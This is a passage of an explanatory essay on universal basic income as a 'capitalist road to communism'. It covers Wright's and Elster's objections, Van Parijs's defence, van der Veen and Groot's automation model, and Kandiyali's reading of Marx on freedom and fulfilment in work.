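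Suppose an investor can earn 5 percent abroad after tax. With an 80 percent tax at home, a factory has to earn 25 percent before tax to match that, so nobody builds factories that would earn 10 or 20 percent. Productivity then grows more slowly, but rising productivity was supposed to pay for the larger grant.

The government could avoid part of the problem by letting firms deduct what they invest. A firm that spends 100 on a machine then pays 80 less in tax, so the machine costs it 20. If the machine brings in 110, the state takes 88 and the firm keeps 22, a return of 10 percent on the 20 it spent. The tax no longer discourages the investment, although the owner may still try to report the profit in another country. But the state now pays four fifths of the cost of every machine, so it will probably want a say in which ones firms buy.

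That would lead towards what Wright called the "mixed road", in which the state controls much of the country's investment but firms still pursue profit. He thought this road could work economically but would be politically precarious, and that only a socialist society could keep raising the grant securely. Two other critics, Adam Przeworski and Johannes Berger, also discussed whether the plan was feasible.

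Wright's preference for socialism rested on the assumptions that abolishing capitalist ownership need not produce an authoritarian, bureaucratic state and that productivity would keep growing under democratic socialism. He believed both but did not defend them. If either was false, he wrote, the mixed road might be the only feasible one.

The Soviet record counts against both. The state was authoritarian throughout, and by the 1980s productivity had stopped or nearly stopped growing. But Wright had a different system in mind. In 2006 he called the Soviet economy "statism", because the state directed production, and reserved "socialism" for an economy in which voluntary associations and democratic debate set the priorities. Soviet failures therefore do not refute his proposal, but they leave it without a national example, so it is hard to know whether it would be any more secure than the mixed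 road.

By then Wright had also become more favourable to basic income. In the 2006 essay, a comment on a reprint of the original article in the journal *Basic Income Studies*, he argued that a generous UBI could move capitalism towards socialism. It would free people from having to take a job, serve workers as a strike fund that never ran out, and help people set up cooperative services such as childcare. But he assumed from the start that the grant would not discourage workers or investors enough to make it unsustainable, so he set aside his 1986 objection without answering it.

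A strike fund would be useless once employers no longer needed workers, but owners could still withhold investment. Another socialist critique, *From post-work to post-capitalism*, objects that UBI would replace wages, which workers can legally bargain over, with a payment run by the state. If wages were disappearing anyway, this would be less an argument against UBI than a reason to find people another way to bargain.

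Owners may resist much smaller payments too. Frase notes that white landlords in Namibia were deeply hostile to a modest basic income trial there and denied the evidence that it helped people.

### Is it fair to people who work?

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected to the plan, arguing that UBI gives people something for nothing and so violates widely held ideas of justice and reciprocity (*Comment on van der Veen and Van Parijs*, 1986, cited in Kandiyali). On this view, it is unfair to make someone who works 40 hours a week support a neighbour who surfs instead, when both are healthy.

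The American philosopher John Rawls made surfers the standard example. In comments on leisure reprinted in the anthology *Basic Income* (2024), he suggested counting leisure among the goods a society distributes. Surfers who could work eight hours a day but choose not to already have eight more hours of leisure than people with jobs. On his view, that extra leisure is their share, and they have no claim to public money as well.

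Socialists who want people to share unavoidable work make a related complaint. *Post-Work Socialism* (2022) argues that any account of freedom and leisure should start with how society organises necessary labour. A grant lets each person refuse a job, but somebody still has to clean the hospital. If a town of 100 adults needs 400 hours of such work a week, each could do four hours. With a grant, ten people might each do 40 hours for high pay while the others did none. Many people would think this fair because the ten had agreed to it, but it would still divide the town between people who clean and people who never do.

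Van Der Veen and Van Parijs (1986), in *Universal grants versus socialism*, replied to their six critics in the same issue of *Theory and Society*. Van Parijs gave his best-known answer to the fairness objection later, in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). Suppose two people inherit equal plots of land. One wants to work all day and could farm both plots, while the other wants an easy life. If the first takes over the second's plot, the second can fairly ask for rent. Van Parijs argued that scarce good jobs are like land, because the people who hold them enjoy something valuable that others also want. A tax on wages that pays for a basic income then resembles a rent.

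Gijs van Donselaar, another contributor to the anthology, argues that dividing resources equally can itself cause exploitation. The easy-going owner may never have wanted the land, and collects rent only because somebody else wants it. Van der Veen also took the objection seriously. In his doctoral thesis, *Between exploitation and communism* (1991), he defended the highest basic income a country could afford while respecting other basic rights. But he acknowledged that it would benefit people with little wish to work, even those who could earn a lot, and that this raised strong moral doubts.

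The objection weakens as the share of income that comes from work falls. If people produce 90 of every 100 units and a grant takes 40, at least 30 must come from what people produce by working. If machines produce 90, the whole grant can come from what the machines produce. The machines' owners may reply that they paid for them, but that is a claim about property and investment, not about how hard anyone works.

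### Two kinds of machine

In *The Universal Basic Income*, Van Parijs (2013) still regarded a gradually rising basic income as arguably a capitalist road to what Marx called the "realm of freedom", the part of life in which people do things for their own sake. Van der Veen returned to the idea with the economist Loek Groot because automation had made a post-labour society seem possible, while welfare states had become more unequal and less open to a basic income.

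*Revisiting the capitalist road to communism* (van der Veen and Groot, 2024) distinguishes capital that helps people work, such as a lorry with a driver, from capital that can fully replace them, such as a self-driving lorry. In the model, the government raises the basic income as technology saves labour. In the baseline simulation, the basic income can approach average disposable income without the economy collapsing.

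The paper treats political support separately. It describes two versions of a scenario in which the country also adopts market socialist reforms as technology advances. The reforms make the transition politically viable to some extent, depending on who has power over the technology. In the more promising version, labour and automation capital become more productive at similar rates.

The invented figures below, which are much simpler than their model, suggest why the balance between the two rates might matter.

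| | Start | Similar growth | Automation grows much faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of people using machines | 80 | 240 | 120 |
| Output of machines alone | 20 | 60 | 480 |
| **Total** | **100** | **300** | **600** |
| People's part of output | 80% | 80% | 20% |

With similar growth, people could halve their hours and the country would still produce 180 per head, 120 from people and 60 from machines. If it paid out 90 percent of that as a grant, everyone would get 162, more than the income per head at the start. People would still work, but very little of their income would depend on it. This fits van der Veen and Groot's finding that a country can reach communism, in their sense, before work disappears.

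When automation grows much faster, the country is twice as rich, but four fifths of its output comes from machines that work alone. Whoever controls those machines has a lot to lose from the tax, so a government could more easily start sharing the income while owners still needed people.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) supports the idea that wages need not vanish. In its model, total labour income falls as the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks, but rises with better tools and more capital. If the shrinking lowers labour income by 5 percent a year while better tools add 4 percent and other growth adds 2 percent, labour income still rises by about 1 percent a year, even as automation becomes almost complete. If labour income does collapse, so does workers' saving from wages, and they lose their chance to buy a share of the machines.

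Van der Veen moved partway towards Wright's position by including market socialist reforms. The 1986 plan was to skip socialism, but the updated plan relies on some socialist measures for political support. A country could also spread ownership through UBC. Growiec and colleagues point out that UBC payments rise automatically as the capital stock grows, so parliament does not have to vote for each increase. The owners would then have fewer chances to block increases.

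The paper came out in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* in September 2025 under a new title, *Unconditional basic income and the post-labor world*. It still presents the road as starting from welfare capitalism and skipping socialism.

### Freedom from work or fulfilment in it?

Even if the plan worked, people might not be living under communism. Kandiyali argues that Marx described it in two ways, and that UBI suits only one of them.

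On the first reading, which Kandiyali calls left-libertarian, communism means the freedom to live and work as one wants. This reading depends on how we understand Marx's slogan, "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs". Kandiyali thinks Marx was predicting that people in a society of abundance would work because they wanted to and take what they needed, not requiring them to contribute before they received anything. Marx criticised the first phase of communism for tying what people receive to what they contribute, so he is unlikely to have kept that condition in the higher phase.

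A UBI large enough to live on would come closer to this goal, because people could refuse a job without going hungry and part of their income would no longer depend on what they produced. It would still fall short of Marx's rule, since those who earned more would have more, and everyone would get the same payment whatever they needed. Suppose the payment is 1,000 a month, and one person can live on 700 while another, who uses a wheelchair, needs 1,400. Under Marx's rule, the second person would get twice as much as the first. A country could correct this with extra payments for disability, but officials would then have to decide who qualifies.

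On the second reading, which Kandiyali calls perfectionist, communism means fulfilment in work. This reading comes from Marx's 1844 writings on alienated labour. He wrote that workers under capitalism do not control what they make, do not develop their abilities by making it, cannot use their human capacity to work freely and creatively, and see one another as rivals. In fulfilling work, by contrast, a carpenter would enjoy making a table, recognise something of herself in it, and know that it met a need and that the family who ate at it was grateful.

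Kandiyali considers three reasons to think a UBI would end alienation and finds none of them sufficient.

- It might raise the pay for unpleasant jobs, but a rich stockbroker can be alienated and a poorly paid teacher fulfilled. Marx himself dismissed higher wages as "nothing but better payment for the slave".
- It would remove the pressure to take a job, which Marx did count as part of the problem. But a worker who could leave might still have no control over the product and no sense of community with anyone else.
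- It might give recognition to unpaid carers. But the surfer and the head of a payday-loan company would receive the same payment, so it would not tell anyone that caring is valuable.

He accepts that a UBI would help someone who already wanted fulfilling work, who could then afford to retrain or take a lower wage. Marx would have doubted that profit-seeking firms offer many such jobs. Someone who lived on the grant alone would have little money for travel, the theatre or presents for the children. People would also be free to choose dull work or passive consumption, which Marx did not regard as a good life.

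In his thesis, van der Veen had already separated these two ideals, which he called autonomy and self-realisation. He thought Marx had not seen that they could conflict. People who choose freely may prefer religious contemplation, pleasure or their friends to developing their talents. He chose autonomy. A state that put self-realisation first, he wrote, would want to help people only if they did their best to develop their abilities in work and politics.

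That condition would bring back the difficulty of deciding whose activities count, which Brodsky's judges faced, although van der Veen does not make the comparison. A country could encourage fulfilling work without judging individuals by paying for workshops, training and cooperatives open to anyone.

Automation, which Kandiyali does not discuss, makes freedom from work easier to achieve but may make fulfilment in work harder. In Marx's account, a carpenter's satisfaction comes partly from knowing that someone needed her table. If a machine can supply a better one at almost no cost, she can still make tables, and a UBI would give her the time, but that person no longer depends on her for one. Kandiyali counts nursing, teaching and the care of children and old people as the kind of work Marx valued. People may still want other people to do this work even when machines could.
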